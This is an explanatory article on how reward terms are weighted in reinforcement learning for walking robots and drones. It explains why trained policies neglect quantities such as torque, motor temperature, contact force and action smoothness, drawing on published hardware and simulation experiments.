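# Why learned robot policies ignore a physical quantity, and how the terms of a reward are balanced

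## What is a reward made of several physical terms?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, and a training program gives the result a numerical score and adjusts the controller so that actions followed by high scores become more likely. Engineers train walking robots, robot arms and racing drones this way. A robot's score is usually a weighted sum of several physical quantities, such as speed error, motor torque and joint acceleration, and an engineer chooses the weights.

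### Policy, reward, return, critic and advantage

An operator commands a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg to walk forward at 1 m/s. Fifty times a second, a neural network takes in the joint angles, joint speeds, body tilt and commanded velocity, and outputs a target position for each of the twelve joints. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) train several commercial quadrupeds this way in *Bridging the Gap*. The rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands is the *policy*. After every control step, the training program computes the *reward*, one number for how well that step went. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, treat this number as the definition of the goal, so the learner's only objective is the total reward over the long run.

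That total is the *return*. The most commonly studied version, according to Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, is the discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number slightly below 1. With the common setting of 0.99 and fifty steps a second, a reward one second ahead counts 61% as much as an immediate one, and a reward five seconds ahead counts 8% as much. A gearbox wearing out after three months counts for practically nothing, so wear can influence training only through a term that lowers the reward at once, such as a penalty on torque.

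During training a second network, the *critic*, learns to predict the return from the robot's current state. Suppose the robot walks steadily and earns a reward of 1 at every step. Its discounted return is then 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a well-trained critic outputs about 100. Now the policy tries a slightly different foot placement and the robot stumbles: the reward for that step drops to 0.8, and the critic puts the return from the new state at only 97. Compared with the prediction, the action scored

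0.8 + 0.99 × 97 − 100 = −3.17.

This difference is the *advantage* of the action. Practical algorithms also add the differences from the steps that follow, giving later steps less weight. The next update lowers the probability of that action in that state if the advantage is negative and raises it if the advantage is positive. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for legged robots, works this way and also limits how much each update can change the policy.

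The advantage, like the reward, is a single number. If a stumble and a burst of motor torque lower the return by the same amount, they produce the same advantage, so the advantage does not show which physical quantity was responsible.

### The weighted sum

Sabatini and colleagues write the reward at each step as

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

Each rᵢ is a *reward term*, which the training program computes from one physical quantity, and each wᵢ is the *weight* of that term. Because the return is also a sum, it equals the return from speed tracking plus the return from torque, and so on for the other terms.

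*Task terms* measure the job itself, in this case how closely the robot's velocity matches the command. *Behaviour terms* measure how the robot does the job: its torque, contact forces and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) makes this split and calls the two groups base and auxiliary rewards. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same split, between task terms and "regularisers". Deciding which group a term belongs to takes some judgement. A penalty on body tilt concerns how the robot walks, but a robot that cannot stay upright never learns to walk. Freitag and colleagues put a term in the task group whenever it helps the robot learn the task.

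Most terms have one of two shapes. The usual tracking term is an exponential,

exp(−error² / width),

which equals 1 when the error is zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Sabatini and colleagues use a width of 0.25 for velocity. With a command of 1 m/s, a robot that walks at 0.9 m/s then scores 0.96, one at 0.75 m/s scores 0.78, one at 0.5 m/s scores 0.37, and one that stands still scores 0.02. The curve is steepest at an error of about 0.35 m/s. It is nearly flat close to the commanded speed, where further accuracy earns very little, and it flattens again far from it, where a robot that has not yet learned to walk gains little from moving slightly faster.

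Behaviour terms are more often squared penalties, which multiply the square of the quantity by a negative weight. Doubling the torque quadruples the penalty, while a small torque adds almost none. The exponential keeps the total tracking reward within a fixed range, but a squared penalty has no limit, so a violent enough movement can produce a penalty larger than any reward the robot could get by tracking well.

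Reward terms can take other forms too. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, use 23 terms to train walking policies for up to fifty robots. These include a penalty that starts only when a joint exceeds 90% of its maximum speed, a count of collisions between the robot's own parts, and a small constant reward for not having fallen. If the penalties outweigh the tracking terms at some step, Bohlinger and Peters replace the negative total with zero before adding part of the constant reward. At such a step, more torque doesn't lower the reward, however large the weight on the torque penalty.

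The idea of adding weighted physical quantities is older than reinforcement learning on robots. Optimal control, the branch of engineering that computes the cheapest way to steer a system, has long used a quadratic cost:

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

The vector x holds the deviations from the desired state, u holds the control inputs, such as motor torques, and Q and R are matrices of weights. If both matrices are diagonal, the cost is a weighted sum of squares. Choosing weights was therefore an early problem in control engineering, and one rule of thumb for it, Bryson's rule, is still in use. The modern reward resembles this cost near the commanded speed. For small errors, exp(−error²/0.25) is approximately 1 − 4 × error², so the tracking term behaves like a squared penalty.

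### A published reward, term by term

*HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to widen the range of simulated physics during training. It gives the full reward used for a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. The reward has fourteen terms, listed here by the size of their weights.

| Quantity | Form of the term | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the body | squared deviation from target height | −5.0 |
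| Tilt of the body | squared | −2.5 |
| Vertical velocity | squared | −2.0 |
| Forward and sideways velocity | exponential tracking term | +1.25 |
| Turning velocity | exponential tracking term | +1.25 |
| Hip joint position | absolute deviation from default pose | −0.4 |
| Time each foot spends in the air | seconds above 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Roll and pitch velocity | squared | −0.05 |
| Thigh and calf joint position | absolute deviation from default pose | −0.04 |
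| Change in motor command between steps | squared | −0.02 |
| The same change, normalised | magnitude | −0.02 |
| Joint torque, normalised | squared | −0.0002 |
| Joint power per unit of mass | magnitude | −0.00002 |
| Joint acceleration, normalised | squared | −0.00000025 |

Only the two velocity-tracking terms measure the commanded task, and together they can contribute at most 2.5 per step. The foot air-time term rewards long strides, and all the other terms are penalties.

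The weights range from 5 down to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of twenty million. Joint acceleration has the smallest weight, but a term's effect also depends on the unit and typical size of the quantity being weighted, and squared joint accelerations are very large numbers. Bai and colleagues do not state how they normalise theirs, so this example uses the reward from Sabatini and colleagues, who put the same weight of −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on plain squared joint acceleration for the Go2 and two similar robots. A joint whose speed changes by 2 radians per second within one control step of 0.02 seconds accelerates at 100 rad/s². If all twelve joints do so at once, the sum of squares is 12 × 100² = 120,000, and the penalty is 0.03. At 500 rad/s², which might occur during a hard landing, the sum is three million and the penalty is 0.75, half of the 1.5 that the same robot can receive for perfect forward tracking.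 These accelerations are illustrative rather than measured, but they show that the term with the smallest weight can be among the larger penalties in the reward at some moments and close to nothing at others.

The choice of unit can change a weight by orders of magnitude. Measuring acceleration in degrees instead of radians would multiply its square by about 3,300, so the weight would have to shrink to 7.6 × 10⁻¹¹ to leave the reward unchanged. The robot's size also affects the weight. For ANYmal, a heavier quadruped, Sabatini and colleagues use a torque weight of −10⁻⁵, a twentieth of the weight for the smaller Unitree robots. The two penalties are equal when ANYmal's torques are about 4.5 times those of the Unitree robots.

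Comparing weights between papers is riskier still. Bohlinger and Peters give joint acceleration a coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁶, twenty times the one just discussed. However, they average the squares over the joints, while the other papers add them up, so on a twelve-joint robot their coefficient per joint is 4.2 × 10⁻⁷. They also give forward tracking a higher weight, 2.0 against 1.5. Relative to tracking, their acceleration penalty is therefore only about 25% larger. (They multiply every coefficient by the length of the control step too, but this cancels out in the ratio.) For changes in the motor command, the same corrections reduce a 300-fold difference between the printed weights to about 19-fold, and part of that may come from how each set-up scales its commands.

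Several of the fourteen quantities in the table also rise and fall together. A jerky gait has large changes in motor command, large accelerations and usually high torque, so penalizing one of them tends to reduce the others. This makes it harder to judge a single term's influence from its weight, or even from its average contribution to the reward.

### Why training happens in simulation

A policy needs more practice than a physical robot can easily provide. Sabatini and colleagues simulate 8,192 robots at once on one graphics card, for 24 steps in each of 800 rounds of training. At 0.02 seconds a step, that is about 36 days of robot time, much of it with policies that cannot yet walk. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists the advantages of simulation as safety, low cost and the ability to run thousands of robots in parallel, faster than real time. Engineers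 then copy the finished policy to the hardware. Bai and colleagues did this without retraining, and tested the Go2 with its legs lengthened by 15 cm and with iron balls of 3 or 5 kg attached to its body.

Researchers call the difference between a simulator and the real world the reality gap. A policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. Several of the omissions that Aljalbout and colleagues describe are directly relevant to the behaviour terms. Most simulators treat a motor as delivering any commanded torque instantly. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, and typically leave out wear and heat. A simulated robot can therefore slam its joints back and forth for hours without harm. The penalties on torque, acceleration and jerk stand in for the damage that the simulator does not represent, and if the policy ignores them, that damage appears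 only on the real robot.

The reward can also contain quantities that nobody can measure after deployment. A simulator provides exact collision data, while a real robot may have no sensor for collisions. The critic can use such quantities too, because the robot does not need the critic once training is over. Bai and colleagues give their critic signals that exist only in simulation, while restricting the policy to what the robot can sense.

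### What it means to neglect a quantity

A *neglected quantity* is one that stays at about the same level whether the policy is trained with the full reward or with the weight of that quantity's term set to zero. For example, torque is neglected if the robot walks with the same average torque in both cases.

A neglected quantity can be low. A robot walking at 1 m/s may have gentle footfalls whether or not the reward contains a term for contact force. A quantity can also be neglected when its penalty is large. Holding up the body takes some torque in any gait, and the penalty for that torque lowers the reward without changing which action is best. Because terms overlap, the penalty on changing motor commands might already keep joint acceleration low. Removing the joint acceleration term would then change nothing, and joint acceleration would count as neglected even though its level is acceptable.

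A policy may ignore a physical quantity such as torque for two reasons. The first is that ignoring it is optimal under the reward. If every available reduction in torque loses more reward through worse speed tracking than it gains, the policy with the highest return does not reduce torque. Whether this happens depends on the exchange rate, which is how much of one quantity offsets a unit of another in the reward. The second is that the highest-return policy would reduce torque, but training stops at a worse one. This second failure does not arise in optimal control with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, because exact formulas give the best controller. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error and is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

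In experiments by Freitag and colleagues, some policies appear to neglect the task because training missed the optimum, and others because the reward itself favoured neglecting it. On four simulated manipulation tasks, they compared ordinary training on the full reward with a schedule that starts with only the task terms and adds the behaviour terms later. With a quarter of the weight on behaviour, the schedule raised the success rate from 62.1% to 97.6% and the average value of the full reward from 0.282 to 0.349. Both sets of policies were scored with the same reward, so ordinary training had evidently not reached the optimum. In some of their other environments, the full reward fell under the schedule. This happened mostly where task performance was poor and the robot could collect the behaviour terms without learning the task, which suggests that ignoring the task gave a higher reward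 as the reward was written. The averages come from three training runs per setting, so the individual figures are somewhat uncertain.

Munn and colleagues report a similar failure when training a simulated humanoid with PPO. As they added objectives, training tended to settle on policies that optimised a single reward term. Both papers propose an alternative to the method they report failing, though Munn and colleagues kept nearly all the standard settings.

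A larger weight is the obvious correction when a quantity counts for too little in the reward, but it can make things worse when training has stopped short. Heavy penalties on behaviour discourage the robot from trying the movements it would need to learn the task.

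## What do robots do when a quantity is neglected?

A physical robot whose policy neglects torque, jerk or contact force may overheat a motor, drain its battery or stamp loudly enough to disturb people in the room. Most experiments on these failures compare a policy trained with an extra reward term to one trained with that term's weight set to zero.

### Change of action between steps

*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) studied jitter on a quadrotor drone. The pilot commands a rate of rotation about each of three axes, and a neural network sets the motors to match it. The baseline was Neuroflight, an earlier controller trained in simulation with PPO. On the real drone, Neuroflight's motor signals oscillated at high frequency, which shortened flights and could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable.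 Only a few of the trained policies were fit to fly.

Neuroflight's reward already contained smoothness terms, which its developers had tuned heavily, so this is not a case of zero weight. Mysore and colleagues took smoothness out of the reward altogether. Their method, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), subtracts two penalties directly from the objective J that the policy update maximises:

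J − λ₁‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ₂‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and s̄ is a random state close to s. The λ₁ penalty grows when the action changes from one step to the next. The λ₂ penalty grows when nearly identical states lead to different actions, which would let sensor noise shake the motors. Both penalties depend only on the policy's outputs, so the critic does not have to learn to predict them. The reward kept only tracking error and a term for minimum thrust.

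These are the averages from the test flights. PID is a conventional feedback controller. Roughness is the average strength of the motor signal's frequency components, with faster oscillations weighted more heavily.

| Controller | Tracking error (deg/s) | Current (A) | Roughness (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| CAPS, λ₁ only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
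| CAPS, λ₂ only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, which Mysore and colleagues describe as an almost 80% cut in power. Its tracking error was also 79% larger, though they judged it still acceptable for flight. The PID controller tracked slightly better than Neuroflight while drawing about a third of the current, so the oscillation did not improve accuracy on the real drone. The comparison between CAPS and Neuroflight is imperfect because it sets ten CAPS policies against the single best Neuroflight policy, and the two rewards differed. The only cleaner test was in simulation. There, PPO trained on tracking error alone tracked about as well with CAPS as without it, and with CAPS the motors peaked below 20% of their range.

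Mysore and colleagues also reproduced the jitter in a problem with no physics. The policy sees the distance to a goal and outputs a step, which should ideally equal that distance. The trained policies jumped by nearly the maximum in one direction or the other and oscillated around the goal. A smoother policy would have scored better, so the jitter here came from training. Mysore and colleagues suspect that policies learn to oscillate early in training and then fail to unlearn it.

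In other problems, violent switching is optimal. Engineers call it *bang-bang control*: the motor runs at full power one way, then at full power the other way, with nothing in between. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, derive when it arises. They consider systems in which an action a, between −1 and 1, has a proportional effect on the motion. At each instant the best action maximises

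σa − c(a),

where σ measures how much a small positive push would improve the future reward, and c(a) is the penalty on the action. Without a penalty this is a straight line in a, and a straight line is highest at one end of the interval. The best action is therefore 1 when σ is positive and −1 when it is negative, however small σ may be. A penalty of |a| makes zero the best action whenever σ lies between −1 and 1. A squared penalty wa² gives intermediate actions, a = σ/2w, up to the limits of ±1. For a given σ, a small enough w still leaves the action at its limit, so a reward can include an action penalty and produce bang-bang control anyway.

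Seyde and colleagues then tested how close trained policies come to this. They replaced the usual policy with one that could choose only the two extreme actions, and trained it on standard simulated tasks with four learning algorithms, including PPO. The restricted policies performed about as well as the unrestricted ones on most tasks. The unrestricted policies also chose mostly extreme actions when walking, running or spinning an object with a finger. When swinging up a pole on a cart, a task with an action penalty, the unrestricted policy used extreme actions for the swing and actions near zero to keep the pole balanced.

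Penalizing a simulated walker and a simulated quadruped for the size of their actions, and for how much those actions changed between steps, made the actions smaller and smoother. The gaits became only slightly more robust to disturbances such as sensor noise, and the quadruped scored lower on the original reward. In tasks that rarely gave a reward, the penalty stopped the unrestricted policies from exploring, and they learned to do almost nothing.

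None of these simulated motors could wear out. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021), which includes field tests on a small aircraft, notes that bang-bang control may be optimal in the simulator, but its switching causes high currents and considerable wear on the aircraft. To address this, the paper uses CAPS instead of an action term in the reward.

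The motor controller can produce similar behaviour. A lower-level controller moves each joint towards the policy's target position by applying torque in proportion to the distance from it, and the gain sets that proportion. In a webinar for the robotics company Humanoid, Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin warned against setting the gain too high. Even a small distance then requires more torque than the motor can produce, so most targets result in full torque in one direction or the other, and training yields a jittery policy. He also advises training for two to five times longer than seems necessary from the reward curve, because the small smoothness penalties take effect late. He based both points on his experience and gave no measurements.

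### Torque, power and posture

Recent hardware experiments give clearer evidence on heat. A motor's heating grows with the square of its torque, and a robot shuts down when any motor gets too hot. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) loaded a Unitree Go2 with 5 kg and commanded it to walk at 1 m/s. A policy trained with an established reward overheated a motor after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. A policy whose reward also penalised predicted motor temperature walked for 174 minutes and 10 km, until the battery was empty. The room was at 22 °C for the first run and 26 °C for the second, so room temperature does not explain the difference.

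The overheating policy drew 244 W and the temperature-aware one 142 W. The robot consumes about 44 W at rest, so the power used for walking fell by about half. Posture explains much of this difference. The overheating policy walked in a crouch, and the temperature-aware one walked upright. When the knee is bent, the body's weight acts further from the joint, so the motor needs more torque to hold it up. The temperature-aware policy walked upright even though Ségas and colleagues had removed the body-height term from its reward.

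In simulation, the crouching policy, which ran hot, followed the commanded speed on stairs more closely by about 0.02 to 0.03 m/s, at a command of 0.8 m/s, but it ended up further from where it should have been on uphill slopes. Its reward included penalties on joint power and on uneven power between joints, but these did not keep the hottest motor cool. With a 5 kg load, the simulated gait was predicted to heat that motor to 131 °C, far above the shutdown limit of about 86 °C. Adding an ordinary squared-torque penalty lowered the prediction to 80 °C, and the temperature term lowered it to 72 °C. A conventional term with a large enough weight therefore gave most of the improvement, but Ségas and colleagues had to use the largest weight at which the robot still learned to walk on all their terrains.

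Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, come closer to a true comparison with zero weight. Their reward has no torque or power term, only a penalty related to motor temperature, and they trained a second policy without that penalty. Under the second policy, a Unitree A1 carrying 3 kg at 1 m/s stopped after about 7 minutes, when its front-left knee motor overheated. With the penalty, the robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until its battery ran out. The exact ratio between these times is uncertain because the runs took place outdoors and started at different motor temperatures. In simulation, with a heavier and lopsided load, the robot trained with the penalty held its body higher, took quicker steps and used much less torque, with similar vertical forces at its feet.

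A policy that neglects temperature can overheat a robot's motors. *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot version of the Disney snowman, whose heavy head rests on small motors inside a costumed neck. When the robot looked upwards and turned its head, a policy trained without a temperature term in its reward heated one neck motor to 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the test to save the motor. With the term, the robot kept up the same motion for an hour, and the motor settled at 77 °C. However, the head followed the animation less closely, with an average joint error of 0.14 radians (8°) in the last minute.

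Even without the temperature term, the reward penalised squared torque, but with a weight of 0.001, compared with 40 for squared error in the neck's position. If torque is in newton-metres, an error of 0.05 radians (about 3°) incurs the same penalty as 10 newton-metres of torque. The reward therefore gave the policy little incentive to reduce torque by letting the head sag.

*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) describes how a strong temperature penalty can make policies walk cautiously even when the motors are cool. It proposes training a normal walking policy first and then a second network that corrects the policy's actions as the motors warm up.

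### Contact force

Walking robots stomp when their training neglects contact force. In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) worked on aibo, Sony's robot dog, because its owners complained about loud footsteps. In simulation, a policy without noise penalties brought the feet down at 0.417 m/s, compared with 0.123 m/s for their quiet policy. Since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, the faster footfalls carried roughly eleven times as much energy. On the real robot, a microphone in the head recorded less noise from the quiet policy than from the policy without penalties over the range of walking speeds they measured, and less than from Sony's two commercial controllers. The penalties do not account for the whole difference, because the quiet policy could also soften the robot's joints before landing.

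The loud policy climbed a slope of 7°, the steepest in the test, while the quietest policy had the lowest slope limit. Watanabe and colleagues had to raise the penalties partway through training, because the robot sometimes learned to stand still when the full penalties applied from the start.

Müller and colleagues isolated the effect of a single reward term on the robot Olaf. When they penalised sudden changes in the feet's vertical velocity, the average sound level over a five-minute run fell by 13.5 dB, a 22-fold drop in sound power. The gait still largely matched the animation. The original reward already penalised torque and joint acceleration, but the footsteps were still loud, so penalties on related quantities do not always make up for a missing term.

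Noise also depends on the floor and the speed. *Minimizing Acoustic Noise* (2025) reports a quadruped's noise on wood, carpet and porcelain tiles. The robot's controller has an adjustable quietness setting, and the quietest setting produced the least noise on all three surfaces but made the robot somewhat slower. On wood, the noise increased as the robot walked faster.

These experiments measured foot speed and sound, which are only indirect signs of force. *QuietWalk* (2026) criticises earlier work on quiet walking for relying on such signs and proposes penalising an estimate of the force itself. Some developers already penalise simulated force directly. Menlo's *Reward Design*, a guide to training the company's Asimov humanoid legs, includes a penalty on ground forces above about 350 N to discourage stomping and protect the robot. The guide does not compare results with and without this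 penalty.

### Foot clearance and slip

A robot saves effort by shuffling. Lifting a foot takes torque and acceleration, and it leaves fewer feet on the ground for balance. On a flat simulated floor, the robot gets the same speed reward whether its foot clears the surface by a millimetre or by five centimetres. In a house, a foot lifted only a millimetre would catch on the edge of a carpet.

Engineers often add reward terms to stop robots dragging their feet. Menlo rewards the time feet spend in the air to discourage shuffling. Watanabe and colleagues do the same for aibo and also penalise sliding feet, and Qian and colleagues penalise a moving foot for departing from a target height. Such terms show that designers expect the problem, but not how badly a robot would drag its feet without them.

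Training on uneven ground can make foot clearance affect the reward without a dedicated term. Ségas and colleagues trained on stairs with steps up to 20 cm high, where a robot that drags a foot trips and loses the speed reward.

Morgenstein describes a related habit in humanoids that he calls "Drunken Robot Syndrome", in which the robot takes many small, hesitant steps to stay upright. He blames the penalty for falling, which is usually the largest in the reward. His explanation is plausible, but his evidence is anecdotal because it comes from a video of one humanoid.

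### Costs that the simulator leaves out

Neuroflight's jitter was already visible in simulation, where its motor signal was eleven times as rough as the PID controller's. However, Mysore and colleagues had no simulated figure for current, so they could not see how much the roughness would increase it. Neuroflight's simulated tracking error, 7.30 deg/s, was the lowest of the five controllers, compared with 9.26 for CAPS and 11.41 for PID. An engineer choosing by simulated tracking error alone would have picked Neuroflight, which drew nearly three times as much current as PID on the real drone.

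Unrealistic physics can also make a rough policy look smooth. NVIDIA's *Training Tips*, a guide based on its team's experience, warns that high friction or damping in the simulator can absorb noisy commands that real hardware will not tolerate. It recommends running the finished policy in a second simulator and checking whether the joints constantly hit their torque or position limits.

Heat is harder to deal with, because adding it to the simulator is not enough. Müller and colleagues model the temperature T of each neck motor as

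dT/dt = −α(T − T₀) + βτ²,

where τ is the torque, T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings, and α and β are constants fitted to 20 minutes of recordings. Their model predicted real temperatures with an average error of 1.87 °C. But motors warm slowly compared with the time over which a policy learns the effects of its actions. On the Go2, according to Ségas and colleagues, an extra 10 W of heat in one motor raises its temperature by only half a degree in 20 seconds, although it would eventually raise it by about twenty degrees. At the usual discount, a penalty 20 seconds away counts for about 0.004% of an immediate one. A penalty on temperature itself therefore hardly distinguishes a hot gait from a cool one.

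Müller and colleagues penalise the rate of warming instead, and allow less warming as the motor approaches its limit. Qian and colleagues do the same, and also start many simulated robots close to that limit so that the penalty takes effect within a 20-second episode. Ségas and colleagues object that the rate depends on the starting temperature as well as the gait, since the same gait heats a cold motor quickly and a hot one hardly at all. They use average squared torque and joint speed over roughly the last second to predict the temperature at which each motor would eventually settle. This prediction changes within a single stride, and the policy does not need to sense temperature.

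Wear is slower still. Müller and colleagues expect softer footsteps to make their robot last longer, but they did not test this.

Communication delay is easier to simulate, and NVIDIA recommends varying it during training so that the policy works despite irregular timing on the robot. Simulating delay does not necessarily expose a bad policy, though. When Seyde and colleagues delayed the sensor readings by six control steps, policies restricted to extreme actions performed about as well as unrestricted ones, but the score measured only task performance and not the strain on the motors.

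Menlo reports that Asimov's walking policy worked on the real robot only after the developers made the simulated motors, timing and sensor inputs more realistic. Changing the reward had not worked. Morgenstein similarly attributes most failures to poor measurement of the robot's physical properties. Neither offers a controlled comparison, but their experience is consistent with the case of Neuroflight, whose reward already included terms for smoothness.

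## When is ignoring a quantity the best response to the reward as written?

A better simulator or longer training won't help if a policy that ignores a quantity earns the most reward. Even if training always finds the policy with the highest return, that policy can ignore a quantity because its term counts for too little in the reward, because the term is flat where the robot operates, because of the shape of the trade-off curve, or because the reward has no term for the quantity.

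### Weights as exchange rates

A weight has a unit, even though papers print it as a bare number. The reward is a plain number, so a weight on squared torque is an amount of reward per squared newton-metre, (N m)². In the reward that Sabatini and colleagues use for three Unitree quadrupeds, the terms for walking speed and torque are

1.5 × exp(−e²/0.25) − 0.0002 × (τ₁² + τ₂² + … + τ₁₂²),

where e is the speed error in m/s and the τs are the torques of the twelve joints in N m.

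Suppose the speed error is 0.2 m/s and the robot can halve it by pushing harder. The tracking term rises from 1.278 to 1.441, a gain of 0.163. With a penalty of 0.0002 per (N m)², that gain offsets an increase of 815 (N m)² in the sum of squared torques. If every joint was working at 10 N m, the sum can rise from 1,200 to 2,015, or about 13 N m per joint. A motor's heating grows with the square of its torque, so the policy that maximizes the reward will produce up to 68% more heat to reduce the speed error by 0.1 m/s. An engineer who thinks the added accuracy doesn't justify that much heat has to change the weights.

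How much extra torque a smaller velocity error can offset depends on the error the robot starts with. Halving the error again, from 0.1 to 0.05 m/s, adds only 0.044 to the reward. That offsets an increase of 219 (N m)² in summed squared torque, or a rise in joint torque from 10 to 10.9 N m.

How much torque the best policy uses also depends on how much accuracy the robot loses by pushing less hard. Suppose the gait with the best tracking takes 10 N m at each joint, and lowering all twelve torques by d costs a × d² of tracking reward. Under the full reward, the best policy lowers them by

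d = 10 × 0.0024 / (a + 0.0024),

where 0.0024 is the torque weight times the number of joints. If a is 0.05, a reduction of 1 N m costs about 3% of the maximum tracking reward. The best reduction is then 0.46 N m, so torque stays within 5% of its level at zero weight. Torque is a neglected quantity in this case, although its weight is not zero and training has made no mistake. If a is 0.002, the best reduction is 5.5 N m, and the same weight more than halves the torque. Real trade-offs need not follow a parabola, but the example shows how a weight that works on one robot or terrain can have almost no effect on another.

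A unit error can accidentally make a policy ignore a quantity. If a programmer records torque in kilonewton-metres and keeps the weight at 0.0002, every squared torque shrinks by a factor of a million. Twelve joints at 10 N m then incur a penalty of 0.00000024 instead of 0.24. The reward gained by halving the speed error would offset the penalty for about 8,200 N m at every joint, far more than a small quadruped's motors can deliver, so the best policy would ignore torque. A weight of 200 would restore the original reward. *A Nonlinear Constrained Optimization Framework for Comfortable and Customizable Motion Planning* (Gulati, Jhurani and Kuipers, 2013) uses dimensional analysis, which keeps track of units, to set the weights on travel time and jerk for vehicles such as robotic wheelchairs.

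The rewards that Sabatini and colleagues list for other robots trade tracking error against torque at very different rates. For ANYmal, the weights on tracking and torque are 1.0 and 0.00001. Halving a speed error of 0.2 m/s then offsets the penalty on about 10,900 (N m)² of squared torque, enough to raise twelve joints from 40 to 50 N m. In proportion, that is similar to the Unitree quadrupeds. For the Unitree G1, a humanoid, the tracking weight is also 1.0, but the torque weight for the hips, knees and ankles is 0.00000015. If all twelve leg motors worked at 100 N m, the penalty would be 0.018, the same as the loss from a speed error of 0.07 m/s. The best policy for this robot therefore gains almost nothing by saving torque. Sabatini and colleagues note that high rewards on the G1 did not always come with natural movement, but they do not trace this to the torque weight.

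Both of their humanoid rewards also subtract 200 for a fall. Lowering the chance of an immediate fall by one percentage point therefore raises the expected reward by 2, twice the reward for a step of perfect forward tracking. A policy should move quite awkwardly if doing so makes it a little more stable. This gives some support to Morgenstein's view that the penalty for falling makes humanoids take small, hesitant steps.

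The benefit of applying torque often comes later. A robot may push hard now to avoid a speed error one second later, and the discount factor then affects how much torque that benefit can offset. Sabatini and colleagues train two algorithms on the same reward, with a discount factor of 0.99 for PPO and 0.97 for soft actor-critic. At fifty steps a second, a reward gain of 0.163 one second ahead is worth 0.099 now under PPO's discount factor and 0.036 under soft actor-critic's. It therefore offsets 493 (N m)² of immediate squared torque in the first case and 178 (N m)² in the second. The optimal policies for the two discount factors could use different amounts of torque even though every reward weight is the same.

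### Flat regions

The exponential tracking term is nearly flat when the robot is far from the commanded speed. The table shows the reward gained by reducing the speed error by 0.1 m/s from different starting errors, using the weights for the Unitree quadrupeds. The last column shows how far the torque at each of twelve joints could rise from 10 N m before the torque penalty cancelled that gain.

| Change in speed error (m/s) | Gain in reward | Equivalent squared torque (N m)² | Torque per joint (N m) |
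|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.9 | 0.031 | 156 | 10.6 |
| 0.7 to 0.6 | 0.144 | 720 | 12.7 |
| 0.4 to 0.3 | 0.256 | 1,278 | 14.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.163 | 815 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 to 0 | 0.059 | 294 | 11.2 |

Reducing the speed error by the same amount adds eight times as much reward at an error of 0.4 m/s as at 1.0 m/s. A perfect optimiser compares whole gaits rather than small improvements, so this difference alone does not make standing still optimal. With a command of 1 m/s, the tracking term gives 0.027 for standing and 1.5 for walking at the right speed. Walking is therefore better unless it adds more than 1.47 in penalties.

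The flat part of the speed-tracking reward matters when the robot cannot move fast enough to reach the steep part. Suppose a steep slope and a heavy load limit it to 0.1 m/s. Climbing at that speed earns 0.031 more tracking reward than standing still. If standing takes 5 N m of torque per joint, climbing is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 6.2 N m per joint. If it takes more, the best policy ignores the speed command and stands still.

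In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) saw similar behaviour in a 90 cm humanoid. On stepping stones and balance beams, policies trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle, and the robot never crossed with the exponential tracking term alone. The robot could not measure its position, so they could not use the usual remedy, a reward for approaching a goal position. Instead, they added a bonus of 1.5 per step whenever the forward speed was between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed.

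Stopping could have been optimal under the original reward. If the operator commands no turn, a robot that stands still can collect 3.1 per step, 2.0 for matching the turning command and 1.1 for staying upright. Walking at the commanded speed adds 2.0, for a total of 5.1. If a fall ends the episode and forfeits all later reward, attempting the obstacle is better than stopping only if the chance of success exceeds 3.1/5.1, or 61%, ignoring the penalties and the time spent crossing. The bonus lowers this threshold to 47%.

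However, the finished system had a high success rate on such obstacles, so a gait that was likely to succeed evidently existed. A perfect optimiser would probably have found it without the bonus. Not crossing was therefore more likely a failure of training than the best response to the reward, though the experiment doesn't settle this.

The bonus is deliberately constant within the speed band, so the robot can slow down to climb without losing any of it. Other flat regions of the reward are less obviously intended. Chen and colleagues subtract 2.0 for each body part other than the feet that touches something with more than 1 N of force, so contacts of 2 N and 200 N incur the same penalty. If the robot cannot avoid touching a wall, only other terms or the rules for ending an episode can give it a reason to touch the wall gently.

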